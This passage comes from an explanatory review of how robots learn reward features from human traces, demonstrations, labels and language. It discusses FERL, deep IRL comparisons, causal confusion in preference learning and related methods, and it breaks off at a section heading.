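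Capping the values at 0 and 1 also distorts the shape of the feature. The first states in a trace are the higher member of nearly every pair they belong to, so the loss keeps pushing their values up, and it keeps pushing the values of the last states down. Under the cap, a flexible network does best by giving most of the early states values near 1 and most of the late ones values near 0, with a steep slope between them, whereas the real laptop feature falls evenly with distance.

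The 2022 version drops the upper limit and allows any positive output, which the last step then rescales. But the training details in both versions describe the same output layer, which has no upper limit, and the same rescaling after each pass. The limit may therefore have been a mistake in how the researchers described the method, not in how they ran it.

In either version, the order of the values does not determine their spacing. Squaring every value of a feature that runs from 1 to 0 leaves the starts at 1, the ends at 0 and every pair in the same order, but changes 0.5 to 0.25. Ana's traces fit both features equally well. The spacing that training produces depends on the loss, the smoothness of the network and how densely the arm recorded states. Spacing matters when the robot has to trade one feature against another, such as 10 centimetres of extra height against 10 centimetres less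 clearance. Ana can constrain the spacing a little by adding traces with a start value of 50 per cent.

### Six features on a seven-jointed arm

Bobu and colleagues first tested the method with an expert, someone who knew how the algorithm worked. The expert guided a JACO arm, which has seven joints, and taught six features from scratch:

| Feature | Where a trace starts | Where it ends |
|---|---|---|
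| Table: height above the table | High above the table | At the table |
| Coffee: tilt of the cup | Cup upside down | Cup upright |
| Laptop | Above the laptop | 30 cm away |
| Laptop in a new place | Above the laptop, which moves between traces | 30 cm away |
| Proxemics: closeness to a person, which reaches 90 cm in front but 30 cm to the side | Right in front of the person | On the edge of an imaginary ellipse |
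| Between objects: closeness to two objects and, to a lesser extent, to the gap between them | Above an object, or in the gap | 20 cm away, with some traces that run along the gap |

For each number of traces, the researchers drew ten random sets from the expert's collection and trained a network on each. They compared each network's output with the true formula on 10,000 states from across the arm's reach, many of them far from any trace. They then divided the average squared error by that of an untrained network, so a score of 1 means that training did not reduce the error.

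With the most data, errors for all six features were well below 1 and significantly lower than those of untrained networks (p < 0.0001). Almost any training should beat none, so the results on how much data each feature needs are more useful. Four traces were enough for the table and laptop features to perform well. With more traces, errors fell and the choice of traces mattered less. With ten traces, maps of the learned values closely resembled the true ones for most features.

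"Between objects" was the exception. The network learned roughly where the two objects were but missed the finer shape of the zone around and between them. The cause was probably the input rather than the traces. When the researchers reduced the input from 27 numbers to the nine that mattered, the positions of the hand and the two objects, the network recovered the detail. The full input also includes the positions of the elbow and wrist, which move along with the hand, and a small set of traces can't rule them out.

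The same difficulty was worse when the researchers gave the network both positions and orientations. Besides the 27 position coordinates (three for each of the seven joints and two objects), the arm's state has nine numbers for how the hand is turned. When someone swings the arm away from a laptop, the hand usually turns as well, so a network given all 36 numbers can learn to predict the falling value from the turn. Errors were higher for every feature than when the network received only the relevant kind of input, and considerably higher for proxemics and the laptop in a new place.

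The main results avoid the problem because Bobu and colleagues chose, for each feature, whether to train the network on positions alone or on orientations alone. They also tried automating this choice by training one network on each kind of input, using half of the traces, and keeping whichever predicted the other half better. This method chose correctly in about 85 per cent of experiments. When it chose wrongly, the learned feature was worse than if the network had received all the input. They also suggest asking the person, which is reasonable for Ana, who can say whether she cares about where the cup is or how it is tilted. Four traces were enough in these results, but an expert chose the traces, the network received the right kind of input, and the laptop was in the same place during training and testing.

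Ngui, McBeth and colleagues repeated part of this test on a different arm, a UR5e. They recorded 20 traces for each of the table, laptop and proxemics features on the physical robot, and 20 more with a virtual one in a headset. They then trained on random sets of ten. The two sources gave similar errors, but the virtual arm did better on the laptop feature because it is hard to judge by eye whether a real robot hand high up is directly above a laptop, whereas the headset displayed a translucent column to aim for. In both cases, the learned proxemics zone was wider than the formula's. The researchers think this is because the person giving the traces wanted more distance than the formula allows. If so, the traces captured that person's preference more accurately than the formula did. The researchers provided all the traces themselves, so their study shows that the method works on a second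 robot but doesn't show that newcomers can use it.

### Twelve people with a simulated arm

Bobu and colleagues recruited 12 participants from their campus to test whether other people can teach features. All had a technical background, and 11 were men. Participants could not use the physical robot because of the pandemic, so they dragged a simulated arm across a screen with a mouse.

Participants first watched a video and read a manual with examples of good and bad traces. They then practised by giving ten traces for closeness to a person, and the researchers showed them the feature the robot had learned and explained what had gone well and badly. Next, participants gave ten traces for each of three new features (table, laptop and proxemics) without feedback. The researchers compared the results with 12 sets of expert traces from the same simulator and with 12 untrained networks per feature.

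The participants' features had far smaller errors than the untrained networks (p < 0.0001). The difference between participants and experts was not significant (p = 0.0964), but this doesn't show that participants taught as well as experts. If the two groups were really equal, a gap at least this large would still turn up about one time in ten, and the conventional threshold for significance is one in twenty. As in the earlier study of corrections, 12 people are too few to rule out a moderate gap. To show that the groups were equal for practical purposes, the researchers would have had to decide in advance how small a gap doesn't matter, then show that the true gap is very probably smaller. They don't claim the groups were equal, and they say they expect newcomers to do somewhat worse. The gap may well matter, since rewards that combined three of the participants' features had no reliable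 advantage over deep IRL.

In a questionnaire, participants reported that they could think of traces to give, understood how the traces affected the result and believed that they had taught successfully. There was weaker evidence that they found teaching easy, and several blamed the mouse. One knew what to show but found it frustrating to do on a screen. Using a real arm would remove that obstacle but might add others, such as the effort of moving a heavy joint. Participants who did better than average on all three features were also more certain, before seeing any results, that the robot had learned correctly (p = 0.001). People may therefore be able to tell how well they have taught, which would help a robot decide whether to ask for more traces.

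The study did not test whether people can identify the feature a robot is missing. The researchers told participants which feature to teach, and during training they displayed the practice feature as a coloured map of 10,000 states so that everyone understood it in the same way. At home, when the robot stops after a push and asks Ana to teach it a missing feature, she has to work out which one. Bobu and colleagues argue that someone who has just corrected a robot knows what they were correcting. That is plausible when the mug is over the laptop, but less so when a movement just looked wrong. If the robot raised a false alarm, there is no missing feature to teach.

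A robot might help its teacher by being more specific about what it needs to learn. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) describes a user study with a real Franka arm in which the robot, before asking for demonstrations, either acts out what it has learned so far or names the feature it has not understood, such as the laptop or the person. Naming a feature narrows the teacher's task, but the robot can't name a feature that nobody has listed.

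### Features that don't fit the definition

The six features in these tests vary smoothly with the arm's position or orientation, unlike many things people care about.

Bobu and colleagues give comfort as an example of a feature too abstract to teach. Ana might feel uneasy when the arm works near her, but she may not know which positions make her most uneasy or which path the arm would have to follow for the feeling to fade. Some of her unease could also come from the arm's speed or noise. She could try to break comfort into parts, such as distance from her face, and teach those, but then she would be doing the analysis that the robot's designers couldn't do for her in advance.

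Constraints are easier to describe but still awkward to teach. Suppose the arm must never enter a zone around a candle, and anywhere outside is equally safe. The feature is 1 inside the zone and 0 outside. A trace from the candle outwards is valid because the definition allows neighbouring states to have the same value, but the ordered loss pushes the value of every earlier state above that of every later one. A network that learns from long traces will therefore learn a slope instead of a sharp edge, so the robot may treat the area just inside the zone as tolerable and, when outside, keep further away than it has to. Very short traces across the boundary would help, but Ana would need to give many of them all round the zone, which Bobu and colleagues expect people to find cumbersome.

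In principle, a person could also show the robot that a feature is flat by recording a trace along which its value stays the same. The expert did something similar for "between objects", with traces along the gap that had equal start and end values. Under the rules above, such a trace still produces ordered pairs, which contradict the two equal values. In their 2026 work, Ngui and colleagues handle this case with a "no preference" trace, which has its own loss that encourages equal values for all its states.

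As it stands, the method cannot learn features that depend on speed or past events. The network takes one state at a time as input, and that state contains positions and orientations but no velocities. An arm that moves quickly past a vase goes through the same states as one that follows the same path slowly, so both get the same feature values. Adding velocity to the state would let a network represent "fast near fragile things". Teaching this feature would still be difficult, because Ana would have to move the arm quickly next to the vase and then gradually slow it down while keeping it just as close. Bobu and colleagues mention slowing down near objects as a case where people may struggle to give informative traces. A rule such as "rinse the sponge before wiping the table" depends on what happened earlier, which no single state records unless a designer adds a memory of past events.

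A different problem arises when the value doesn't fall steadily along any path from its highest point to its lowest. Suppose Ana's laptop sits on a strip of bare wood with loose papers all around it. She minds coffee over the laptop most, over the papers somewhat less, over the strip only a little because a spill there might spread, and over the rest of the table not at all. Any movement from the laptop to the empty part of the table crosses the strip and then the papers, so the value falls, rises and falls again. With start and end values, she can split the movement into two traces, one from the laptop at 100 per cent to the strip at 20, and the other from the papers at 60 to the empty table at zero. This works if her percentages are about right. A feature that is bad at both extremes takes less care to teach. If the hand can be too high or too low, she gives some traces that come down to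 the right height and others that go up to it.

Some preferences don't depend on the arm's position. Ana may want cups on the table to stand well away from the laptop, wherever the robot is. Moving the arm alone doesn't change the distance between them, so it can't serve as a trace for this preference. Ngui and colleagues propose that the person keep the robot's motion fixed and move the objects instead. This also helped in their test with a cup beside the laptop, where moving only the arm had failed. When they moved only the laptop, one of their models learned a feature similar to the true one. That model receives each object's position relative to the robot's hand, so moving an object away has the same effect as moving the hand away. Bobu and colleagues' original network still failed to connect the feature with the laptop when given the same traces.

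Ngui and colleagues also tested a conditional preference, in which the robot should avoid the laptop when carrying an open cup but not a closed one. They gave ordinary traces with the open cup and an equal number of "no preference" traces with the closed one. The original network could only learn the same feature for both, because its input contains the positions of objects but not whether a cup has a lid. Two models based on graphs of the scene came close to zero error for the closed cup. Their inputs included the lid because the researchers had listed it by hand, along with properties such as fragile and hot. A trace can therefore teach the robot a new function of its inputs, but someone still has to choose those inputs beforehand.

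## Teaching features first and the reward second

A feature alone doesn't change what a robot does. Once Ana's traces have taught the robot to measure closeness to her laptop, it still has to learn how much that closeness matters to her compared with height. Bobu and colleagues use an approach they call divide and conquer. In their method, Feature Expansive Reward Learning (FERL), people first teach features with traces, and the robot then learns how much weight to give each one from ordinary corrections or demonstrations.

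### The case for two stages

When Ana guides the arm around her laptop at a height of 25 centimetres, her path depends on which features she cares about and how she balances them. She might have gone lower if there had been no books in the way, or kept further from the laptop if that had not made the path much longer. The robot observes only the resulting path, so if it starts from the raw state, it has to learn both the features and the trade-off from the same few demonstrations.

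A learned reward can reproduce every demonstration and still fail on a new trip, because many different rewards fit the same demonstrated paths. The deep IRL network in Bobu and colleagues' experiments has about 20,000 parameters, which ten demonstrations cannot determine. The demonstrations provide little information about states far from their paths, so the network's values there depend largely on chance differences in training.

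A trace concerns one feature, so it doesn't depend on how the person trades that feature off against others. It also compares individual states, including bad ones, whereas a demonstration is evidence only about the reward of a whole path. Once the robot has its features, it needs only one weight for each. If there are three features, a few demonstrations can narrow down the three weights considerably.

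FERL still has nearly as much to learn overall as the deep IRL network, because each of its feature networks has about 6,000 adjustable numbers, so three features have about 18,000. But traces determine these numbers, and demonstrations or corrections only have to determine the feature weights. The argument for teaching features first therefore depends on the traces being clear. If they are ambiguous, like those that Ngui and colleagues recorded with a cup beside the laptop, the robot learns the wrong feature, and no choice of weights can correct it.

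Bobu and colleagues conclude that teaching features first produces a reward that generalises better for the same human effort. This conclusion also assumes that feature traces take no more effort than the demonstrations they replace, and that the person teaches every feature that matters.

### Earlier attempts to build features from demonstrations

Before FERL, several researchers tried to extract features from the demonstrations themselves. Bobu and colleagues review four such methods.

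Ratliff and colleagues (2007) added features in rounds using regression trees, which apply a series of yes-or-no tests to the inputs and then return a number. They trained the trees to distinguish an expert's trajectories from other trajectories. The method could handle large state spaces and any continuous reward function. However, an engineer still had to supply the base features that the trees tested, and later methods did much better when the demonstrators were not experts.

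Levine, Popović and Koltun (2010) built features by joining simple conditions with "and". For Ana, one such feature might be "over the laptop and more than 30 centimetres up". The method worked well in worlds with a limited number of separate states, but it doesn't suit an arm that moves continuously. It also relied on someone having already designed components with whole-number values that could be combined to express the reward.

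Vernaza and Bagnell (2012) compressed the raw state with principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most. Applying it to demonstrations assumes that what varies most is what matters, but a feature can vary little because it matters. If Ana takes care to hold her mug upright in every demonstration, its tilt hardly varies, and the analysis would discard it.

Choi and Kim (2013) inferred the features and the reward together, assigning a probability to each possibility. Their features were binary (present or absent), so it would take many of them to represent a preference that fades gradually with distance.

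All four methods take their evidence from demonstrations, so they share the ambiguity. *ELEMENTAL* (2024) also uses demonstrations but adds outside knowledge from a vision-language model, which handles both images and text. The model writes the features as code, and inverse reinforcement learning then trains a reward and a policy (a rule for how to act). If a feature's total differs greatly between the demonstration and the learned behaviour, the model's instructions suggest rescaling, rewriting or discarding it. This check catches features that inverse reinforcement learning cannot match, but not features that match well and only occur alongside what the person cares about.

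### Adding a feature during a task

The 2021 version of FERL works online, meaning that the robot learns while it carries out a task:

1. The robot plans a path with its current features and weights and starts to follow it.
2. The person pushes the arm. The robot records the deviation 100 times a second and uses the first recording to estimate β, its confidence that its features explain the push.
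3. If β is 0.1 or more, the robot updates its weights as usual. If β is lower, it stops and asks for feature traces.
4. It trains a new feature on the traces and adds it to the list with a weight of zero, so the addition alone doesn't affect its plans.
5. The arm returns to where it was before the teaching. The robot then goes back to the push it could not explain and uses it to update the weight of whichever feature changed most. After teaching, this is the new feature.
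6. It plans a new path and continues.

The threshold of 0.1 came from limited tuning, and its meaning depends on how the robot measures effort. So the earlier example, where β was 0.23, doesn't show that a real robot would have ignored Ana's push.

Bobu and colleagues use the usual weight update for corrections, but with a minus sign, so the weights define a cost that the robot tries to keep low. A positive weight therefore means the robot should avoid something.

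Suppose the laptop feature ranges from 0 to 1 and adds up to 6 along the planned path. Ana's push implies a path on which the feature adds up to 2. With a step size of 0.1, the weight changes from 0 to 0 − 0.1 × (2 − 6) = 0.4. For a reward that the robot maximises, the new weight would be −0.4.

Whether this changes the path depends on the other features. Suppose height has a cost weight of 1 and totals 4 on the path over the laptop and 5 on the detour. Before the update, the costs are 4 and 5, so the robot goes over the laptop. After it, they are 4 + 0.4 × 6 = 6.4 and 5 + 0.4 × 2 = 5.8, so the robot takes the detour.

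The procedure doesn't test the new feature before using it. Bobu and colleagues suggest that the robot could re-estimate β with the feature included, because a good feature should make the original push easy to explain. The robot could also show the person a picture of the feature, or motions that result from it, and let the person accept or reject the feature.

### Starting with no features

The 2022 version adds an offline setting, in which a person teaches the robot before it begins work. The feature list starts empty. The person gives traces for one feature, the robot learns it, and they repeat this for as many features as the person wants. The person then gives a few demonstrations of the whole task.

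The robot learns the weights from these demonstrations with the maximum entropy method of Ziebart and colleagues, using learned features in place of hand-made ones. In each of 50 rounds, it plans the best path under its current weights between the start and goal of every demonstration, then uses these paths to estimate the feature totals that the weights predict.

With offline FERL, no one has to write formulas, but someone still has to think of the features beforehand. Ana knows her own wishes better than a designer does, but she may not think of the candle on the shelf until the arm moves towards it. The robot would then need the online procedure.

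### The comparison with deep IRL when one feature is missing

Bobu and colleagues compared online FERL with deep IRL in three tasks on the JACO arm. In each task, the robot had exact formulas for the tilt of the cup and one other feature but lacked a third. The missing feature was closeness to the laptop in one task, height above the table in another and closeness to a person in the third. The true reward gave equal weight to the missing feature and the second known feature. It gave tilt a weight of zero, to test whether the methods could learn to ignore it.

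The deep IRL network also received the two known features, through its last layer. An expert recorded demonstrations for it, some focused on the missing feature, some on the known one and some on both. FERL received up to ten traces, and deep IRL received up to ten demonstrations. The demonstrations were about twice as long, averaging 61 states against 31 for the traces. FERL also used pushes to learn the weights.

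The researchers first measured how far each learned reward was from the true one on the 10,000 states they had used to test the features. They rescaled all rewards to run from 0 to 1, because stretching or shifting a reward doesn't change which path is best. FERL had a smaller error than deep IRL with every amount of data (F(1,595) = 335.5, p < 0.0001). FERL's error fell steadily with more traces, while deep IRL's showed no such trend. Deep IRL's results also depended more on which ten demonstrations it received (p = 0.025).

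In the second test, the robot planned paths between 100 random pairs of start and goal positions, and the researchers scored these paths with the true reward. FERL's paths were better (F(1,596) = 15.0, p = 0.0001). FERL's rewards also gave higher probability to 100 paths that were optimal under the true reward.

FERL's rewards were much more accurate, but this made less difference to what the robot did. The size of each effect follows from its F value, which compares the variation between methods with the variation left unexplained. The choice of method accounts for about 36 per cent of the variation in reward error that remains after allowing for the task and the amount of data. For path quality, the figure is only about 2.5 per cent after allowing for the task. The second figure is probably small because many trips never come near the laptop or the person, so even a poor reward leads to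 a good path.

The number 595 could also make the evidence seem broader than it is. It corresponds to 600 learned rewards, one for each combination of two methods, three tasks, ten amounts of data and ten random draws. But the draws came from only 20 expert demonstrations per task. The tiny p-value shows that the result doesn't depend on which of these demonstrations each method received, but it isn't evidence that the result holds for other teachers, robots or preferences.

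Bobu and colleagues then replaced the expert's features with those the 12 participants in their user study had taught in a simulator. Deep IRL had an advantage because it kept its expert demonstrations from the real arm, but FERL still had the smaller reward error (F(1,62) = 41.2, p < 0.0001). This is good evidence that an imperfect feature can be useful. However, the participants taught only the missing feature. The other features were exact, and an expert gave the pushes that set the weights. For this test, the researchers measured only the error in the reward, not the quality of the paths.

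### The comparison when the robot starts from nothing

The offline tests were harder for FERL because the robot had to learn every feature. The true reward depended on one, two or three features with equal weights. The table shows the most input each method received, with the number of states estimated from the average lengths.

| Features in the true reward | Input for FERL | Input for deep IRL |
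|---|---|---|
| Height | 10 traces and 1 demonstration (about 370 states) | 10 demonstrations (640 states) |
| Height and laptop | 20 traces and 2 demonstrations (about 750 states) | 20 demonstrations (1,280 states) |
| Height, laptop and person | 30 traces and 3 demonstrations (about 1,120 states) | 30 demonstrations (1,920 states) |

With expert traces, Bobu and colleagues again found a smaller reward error for FERL across the three tasks (F(1,535) = 148.8, p < 0.0001).

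The results for the robot's paths were weaker. Across all three tasks, the two methods did not differ significantly. The researchers suspected that the height task, which deep IRL could learn well, was hiding a difference, so they repeated the analysis without it and found an advantage for FERL (F(1,397) = 5.7). They report a p-value of 0.0097, but this F value corresponds to about 0.017. Both are below the usual threshold of 0.05. However, they left out the height task only after the full analysis had found no significant difference, so the result is less convincing than one from a test planned in advance.

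With the participants' features, FERL had no reliable advantage over deep IRL, even in reward error. Every feature in this test came from participants, and their errors could add up, whereas in the online test an exact formula had covered half of the true reward. Bobu and colleagues point out that people find it hard to judge distances in a 3D scene on a flat screen, and that deep IRL again had expert data from the real arm. They expect a clearer benefit when people guide a real arm.

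If FERL learns a laptop feature that peaks in the wrong place, a weighted sum of features can't represent what Ana wants, even with more demonstrations. Deep IRL may start worse, but its flexible network can in principle keep improving with more demonstrations. FERL is therefore most attractive when a person has little time to teach and can give good traces.

### Reasons for caution about the comparison

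The true reward in every test was a weighted sum of features that the robot either had or was about to learn. FERL assumes this form, whereas the deep IRL network has to learn it. Real preferences may combine features in other ways. Suppose Ana doesn't mind the robot carrying coffee high over the bare table or low over the laptop, but does mind it carrying coffee high over the laptop. If height and closeness to the laptop each run from 0 to 1, her cost is 1 when both are 1 and 0 when either is 0. A weighted sum can't represent this preference, because if it gives zero cost to the first two cases, it also gives zero to the third.

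Ana could teach "high above the laptop" as a separate feature, if she realises this is what she minds. Bobu and colleagues also note that a non-linear function could combine the learned features. Such a function would cover more preferences, but the robot would need more demonstrations to learn it.

The two methods also received different kinds of information. A person who gives traces for the laptop feature tells the robot that this aspect of the task deserves separate attention, which is information deep IRL never gets. FERL's advantage could come from the information in the traces, from learning in two stages, or from both. Training a single network on demonstrations and traces together would be one way to find out. The researchers did test a simpler alternative, in which the robot learned weights for up to ten random features. It did no better than deep IRL, which shows that having few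 weights to learn is not enough without suitable features.

Counting states doesn't measure human effort. For the three-feature task, FERL's teacher makes 33 separate movements and deep IRL's makes 30. Traces are shorter than demonstrations, but the teacher has to choose starting points that cover the space. Participants in the user study rated the effort of giving traces but did not give demonstrations, so the study doesn't directly compare how tiring the two are.

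Bobu and colleagues compared FERL with a deep IRL method based on research from 2016, trying a few settings for each without tuning either extensively. FERL beat this reasonable version of deep IRL when data were scarce, but a method with better safeguards against spurious correlations might have reduced the gap.

### Causal confusion in learned rewards

Research on preference queries provides separate evidence that flexible rewards can fit human input for the wrong reasons. Causal confusion occurs when a model relies on spurious correlations in its training data. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) calls this reward confusion when it happens during reward learning.

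Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, studied this problem in three simulated tasks. They trained each reward network on 52,326 pairs of trajectories, with a computer using the true reward to pick the better trajectory in each pair. They then tested the network on new comparisons and trained a robot to maximise the learned reward.

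| Task | Correct predictions on new comparisons | Success with the learned reward | Success with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feed a person | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratch an itch | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

A reward can predict nearly every choice correctly and still produce bad behaviour. The new comparisons came from the same kinds of trajectories as the training data, but a robot maximising the learned reward moves into states that the training data hardly covered. In the feeding task, almost all trajectories approached the mouth from the front. The network learned to reward a falling signed distance between spoon and mouth. This distance keeps falling after the spoon passes the mouth, so the robot moved the spoon towards the back of the person's head.

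Tien and colleagues then found that removing inputs unrelated to the true reward improved performance in the reaching task almost in proportion to the number removed. It did not help in the feeding task, where the misleading input was the distance from spoon to mouth, which the robot needed. Larger networks were not reliably better. When the simulated person gave some wrong answers, the predictions stayed accurate but the robot's behaviour became much worse.

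Another version of the feeding task resembles the problem of the missing laptop feature. With full information, a robot trained on the learned reward succeeded 97 per cent of the time. When the network could not observe the food, success fell to 4 per cent because the robot spilled the food while moving the spoon to the mouth. A robot with the same limited view succeeded 99 per cent of the time when trained on the true reward, so the missing information had damaged the learned reward even though the robot did not need it to carry out the task.

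The itch-scratching task gives the clearest support for teaching features separately. More comparisons, larger networks and perfect answers did not produce a robot that could scratch, even though the network received all the necessary measurements. Performance improved greatly when the researchers added one input that indicated whether a scratch had just succeeded. They suggest methods for learning such high-level features as future work, with FERL as their example. (Dragan is an author of both papers, so this isn't an outside endorsement.)

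The result shows that having the right feature helps, but not that people could teach this one with traces. A successful scratch depends on touching the target, limiting the force and moving far enough from the previous point of contact. The feature is either on or off and depends on an earlier event, and both properties are hard to teach with traces. Traces would suit the feeding task better. Traces leading away from the mouth in every direction would show that the area behind the head is no better than the area in front, but the same mistake would be possible if they all led forwards.

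These failures don't transfer directly to the deep IRL method that was compared with FERL. Tien and colleagues mostly trained their rewards once, on a fixed set of comparisons, while deep IRL repeatedly compares the demonstrations with the paths that its current reward produces. If that reward sent the spoon behind the head, the next round of training would lower the reward there, because no demonstration went there. This correction works only where the planned paths go during training, and in Bobu and colleagues' experiments these paths had the same starts and goals as the demonstrations.

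### Information about what matters, without separate stages

Later methods also give the robot information about what matters, but they don't teach features in a separate stage. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) adds a short reason to each preference. In the simulated tasks, a robot had to choose the larger of two cubes. During training, the larger cube was always red in the picking task and always blue in the placing task, and the researchers swapped the colours afterwards.

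A network that learned the picking task from preferences alone judged 98 per cent of comparisons correctly before the swap and 54 per cent afterwards, close to chance. Learning both tasks together raised accuracy after the swap to 60 per cent, and adding the reason "the cube is larger" raised it to 82 per cent. The method that uses the reason splits the network's description of a trajectory into a part that relates to the reason and a part that doesn't, and trains the first part to explain the preference. A less strict version reached only 63 per cent, so the benefit depends on how the robot uses the reason.

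Doubling the number of comparisons from 1,000 to 2,000 per task raised the stricter method's accuracy to 91 per cent, while methods without this split improved only slightly. With reasons for a quarter of the comparisons, accuracy was still 78 per cent. This supports the premise that a little direct information about what matters can be more useful than a lot of ambiguous data. However, a computer supplied all the preferences and reasons, and every reason for the cubes was correct.

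*Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2025), from Bobu's group, applies the idea to demonstrations. It uses a language model to determine which parts of the state an instruction concerns. While the reward network learns from demonstrations, a penalty discourages it from reacting to changes in the other parts. The paper reports up to 15 per cent better performance than earlier language-based IRL methods, with up to 4.7 times less data. In both this method and the one with reasons, a single network learns features and reward together. Information about what matters can therefore be used without separate stages, and some of FERL's advantage over deep IRL may come from the information in the traces.

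Researchers have also begun to use FERL as a baseline. In Ngui and colleagues' 2026 tests, FERL's original network and three newer ones all learned the laptop feature from ordinary traces, though one of the newer networks needed more of them. They compared only feature learning and left learning the reward weights to future work.

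## Features from labels, questions and language

Labels, answers and instructions take less effort than feature traces. Some select an existing feature, some define a new one, and some specify when a feature matters. Suppose Ana's robot has a list of 20 named features. She can select "closeness to the laptop" if it is on the list. If it isn't, she can define it by labeling examples until the robot can compute it. If the robot can already measure closeness to the laptop, she can tell it that closeness matters only when the mug is full.

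These jobs are easy to confuse. Picking the word "laptop" out of a list with a language model does not give the robot a way to measure closeness to the laptop. Even if the robot measures closeness perfectly, it may still take an unnecessary detour around the laptop when the mug it carries is empty.

### Selecting features by asking

The most direct way to select features is to ask the person which ones matter. Cakmak and Thomaz studied such questions for robot learners in 2012, and Bullard and colleagues studied feature selection by human teachers in 2018. The robot can only ask about features it already has, and the person must understand them. For example, Ana can say whether the laptop matters, but not whether the fourth entry of the hand's rotation matrix does.

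In *Learning Perceptual Concepts by Bootstrapping from Human Queries*, Bobu, Paxton and colleagues (2021) have a robot learn features such as "near" and "upright", which describe single objects or pairs of them. The robot asks in everyday terms whether the feature concerns a single object, whether absolute or relative position matters, and whether the objects' sizes matter. Each question covers a group of inputs, so one answer can remove several numbers from the network's input. In simulations, the three answers considerably sped up learning for all nine features tested.

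A person can also select the relevant features one choice at a time. Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, add two questions to the ordinary preference query: which option the person prefers on each feature, and which features decided the overall choice. The robot assumes that every feature the person left out is irrelevant. It swaps the values of those features between the two options, keeps the person's answer, and adds the result to its training data. If someone names two features out of ten, the other eight can be swapped in 255 combinations.

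These extra comparisons assume that a person doesn't care about the features she leaves out of her explanation, which can be wrong. Suppose Ana prefers path B, which avoids the laptop, to path A, which is lower, and explains that she chose B because of the laptop. The robot swaps the heights and records that she also prefers B when B is the lower path. That is true, but a robot trained on both comparisons will give height a weight of zero, because she chooses B once when it is higher and once when it is lower. Ana does care about height, but she didn't mention it because the laptop mattered more. The feature-by-feature questions can correct the mistake, since she would answer that she prefers the height of path A.

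Peng and colleagues tested the method on choosing mushrooms and booking flights, with rewards that were weighted sums of known features. Using both kinds of information worked better than using either alone, and participants in a user study did not find the longer questions significantly more effort. The method needs preferences that can be broken down into features but, as the researchers note, someone may prefer a football to a basketball without caring about bounciness, colour or size.

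### Defining a feature with labels

A robot at home doesn't receive a tidy list of object positions. A depth camera gives it a point cloud, which is a set of points on the surfaces the camera can see. Learning a feature directly from point clouds can take thousands of labelled examples, far more than Ana would provide. Bobu and colleagues get round this with a simulator, which holds the exact position, orientation and size of every object:

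1. The simulator places two objects in a scene, such as a mug and a can.
2. The person labels the scene 1 if the feature is present (the mug is near the can) and 0 if it isn't.
3. A small network learns to predict these labels from the objects' exact geometry.
4. The simulator generates 80,000 random scenes, and the small network labels them all.
5. A larger network learns to predict the new labels from point clouds of the same scenes.

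The robot uses only the larger network during operation, so it no longer needs the exact geometry. The person provides labels for the easy problem, and the computer generates the data for the hard one.

Random scenes are often uninformative. For most of the features tested, fewer than one random scene in ten was a positive example, because two objects dropped at random rarely end up one above the other. The person can solve this by arranging the scenes, but an expert took 10 minutes to arrange 100, compared with 2 minutes to label 100 that the robot had arranged. The robot can also choose better scenes itself. It can pick a scene that the small network scores close to 0.5, where the network is least certain, or slightly alter a scene the person has already labelled as positive. Mixing these two strategies with random scenes worked best overall.

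With 500 labels, or about 10 minutes of an expert's time, most of the nine features classified at least 80 per cent of test scenes correctly, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. A network trained directly on point clouds with the same number of labels eventually reached about 70 per cent for the three simplest features, "near" and two versions of "above". It did no better than guessing on the other six, which depend on the shapes of objects, such as which way up a bowl is or where the front of a mug is. The researchers also used the learned features to choose where a real Franka arm should place objects it had not seen before. The chosen positions were good, but some of the objects the arm moved collided with their neighbours because the features did not account for collisions.

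A computer with access to the correct answers generated all the labels in the measured results. The method tolerated roughly 1 to 10 per cent of labels being wrong, but these errors were random. People are more likely to make mistakes in borderline scenes, such as when a mug is arguably near the can, and the robot asks about those scenes most. Labels of 0 and 1 also contain less information about gradual change than a feature trace. If Ana labels mugs 5 and 10 centimetres from the laptop as "near", the robot can't learn from those labels which distance is worse.

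### A personal feature from preference queries

Katz and colleagues learn a new feature from a person's choices between pairs of trajectories, without asking about the feature itself. They start with four hand-made features for driving, which measure keeping to a lane, keeping to a speed, heading straight and avoiding another car. A small network adds a fifth, and training adjusts this feature and its weight together until the whole reward predicts the person's choices.

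Fifteen licensed drivers each answered 100 preference queries. The researchers used 70 to train the network and 30 to help choose the best of 40 training runs, then tested the reward on 75 further queries. The extra feature improved predictions for 14 of the drivers, by 2 to 21 per cent. The exception was the driver whose choices the hand-made features already predicted best. The extra feature also made the best trajectories more specific to each driver. With only the hand-made features, nearly all the drivers' rewards led to the same route, even though their answers differed.

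The learned feature is harder to interpret than one taught with traces. For one driver, it combined heading straight, staying on the road, avoiding the other car and keeping up with traffic. This is unsurprising because the network has about 600 parameters but only 70 answers to learn from, and the answers don't indicate which aspect of the driving they concern. A second learned feature was largely redundant.

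The choice of inputs also limited the network. It received the distance between the two cars but not which was in front, so it could not express a preference for being ahead rather than behind. When Katz and colleagues added an input related to whether the gap was growing or shrinking, the feature learned from the same driver's answers showed a preference for being in front.

### Selecting features with a language model

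Language models are trained on a great deal of text about mugs, laptops and kitchens, so they may be able to select the features relevant to a short instruction. *Learning with Language-Guided State Abstractions* (Peng, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2024) tests this with robots that imitate demonstrations without learning a reward. The method first converts the camera image into a list of objects and their properties. It then gives GPT-4 the instruction and asks, for each type of object and each colour or texture, whether it matters to the task. The robot learns from a version of the image in which everything except the matching objects is blanked out.

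The person supplies the instruction and can supply the demonstrations, though a computer generated them in the experiments. The language model supplies general knowledge, such as which of the 29 object types can hold drinking water. In one version, the person can also correct the model's list.

The researchers had eighteen participants write the lists themselves for tasks such as picking up "something to drink water out of", both from scratch and starting from the model's list. Starting from the model's list took them significantly less time (p < 0.001). Robots that used the model's lists succeeded about as often as those that used lists people had corrected, and both needed fewer demonstrations than robots that learned to imitate from the full image. The first three authors decided which objects counted as correct, so the test measures agreement with their common sense rather than with each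 participant's wishes.

The method selects from what the image-processing software has already found and named. In trials with Spot, a four-legged robot with an arm, most failures occurred because the software located an object but described it badly.

### Preferences the instruction leaves out

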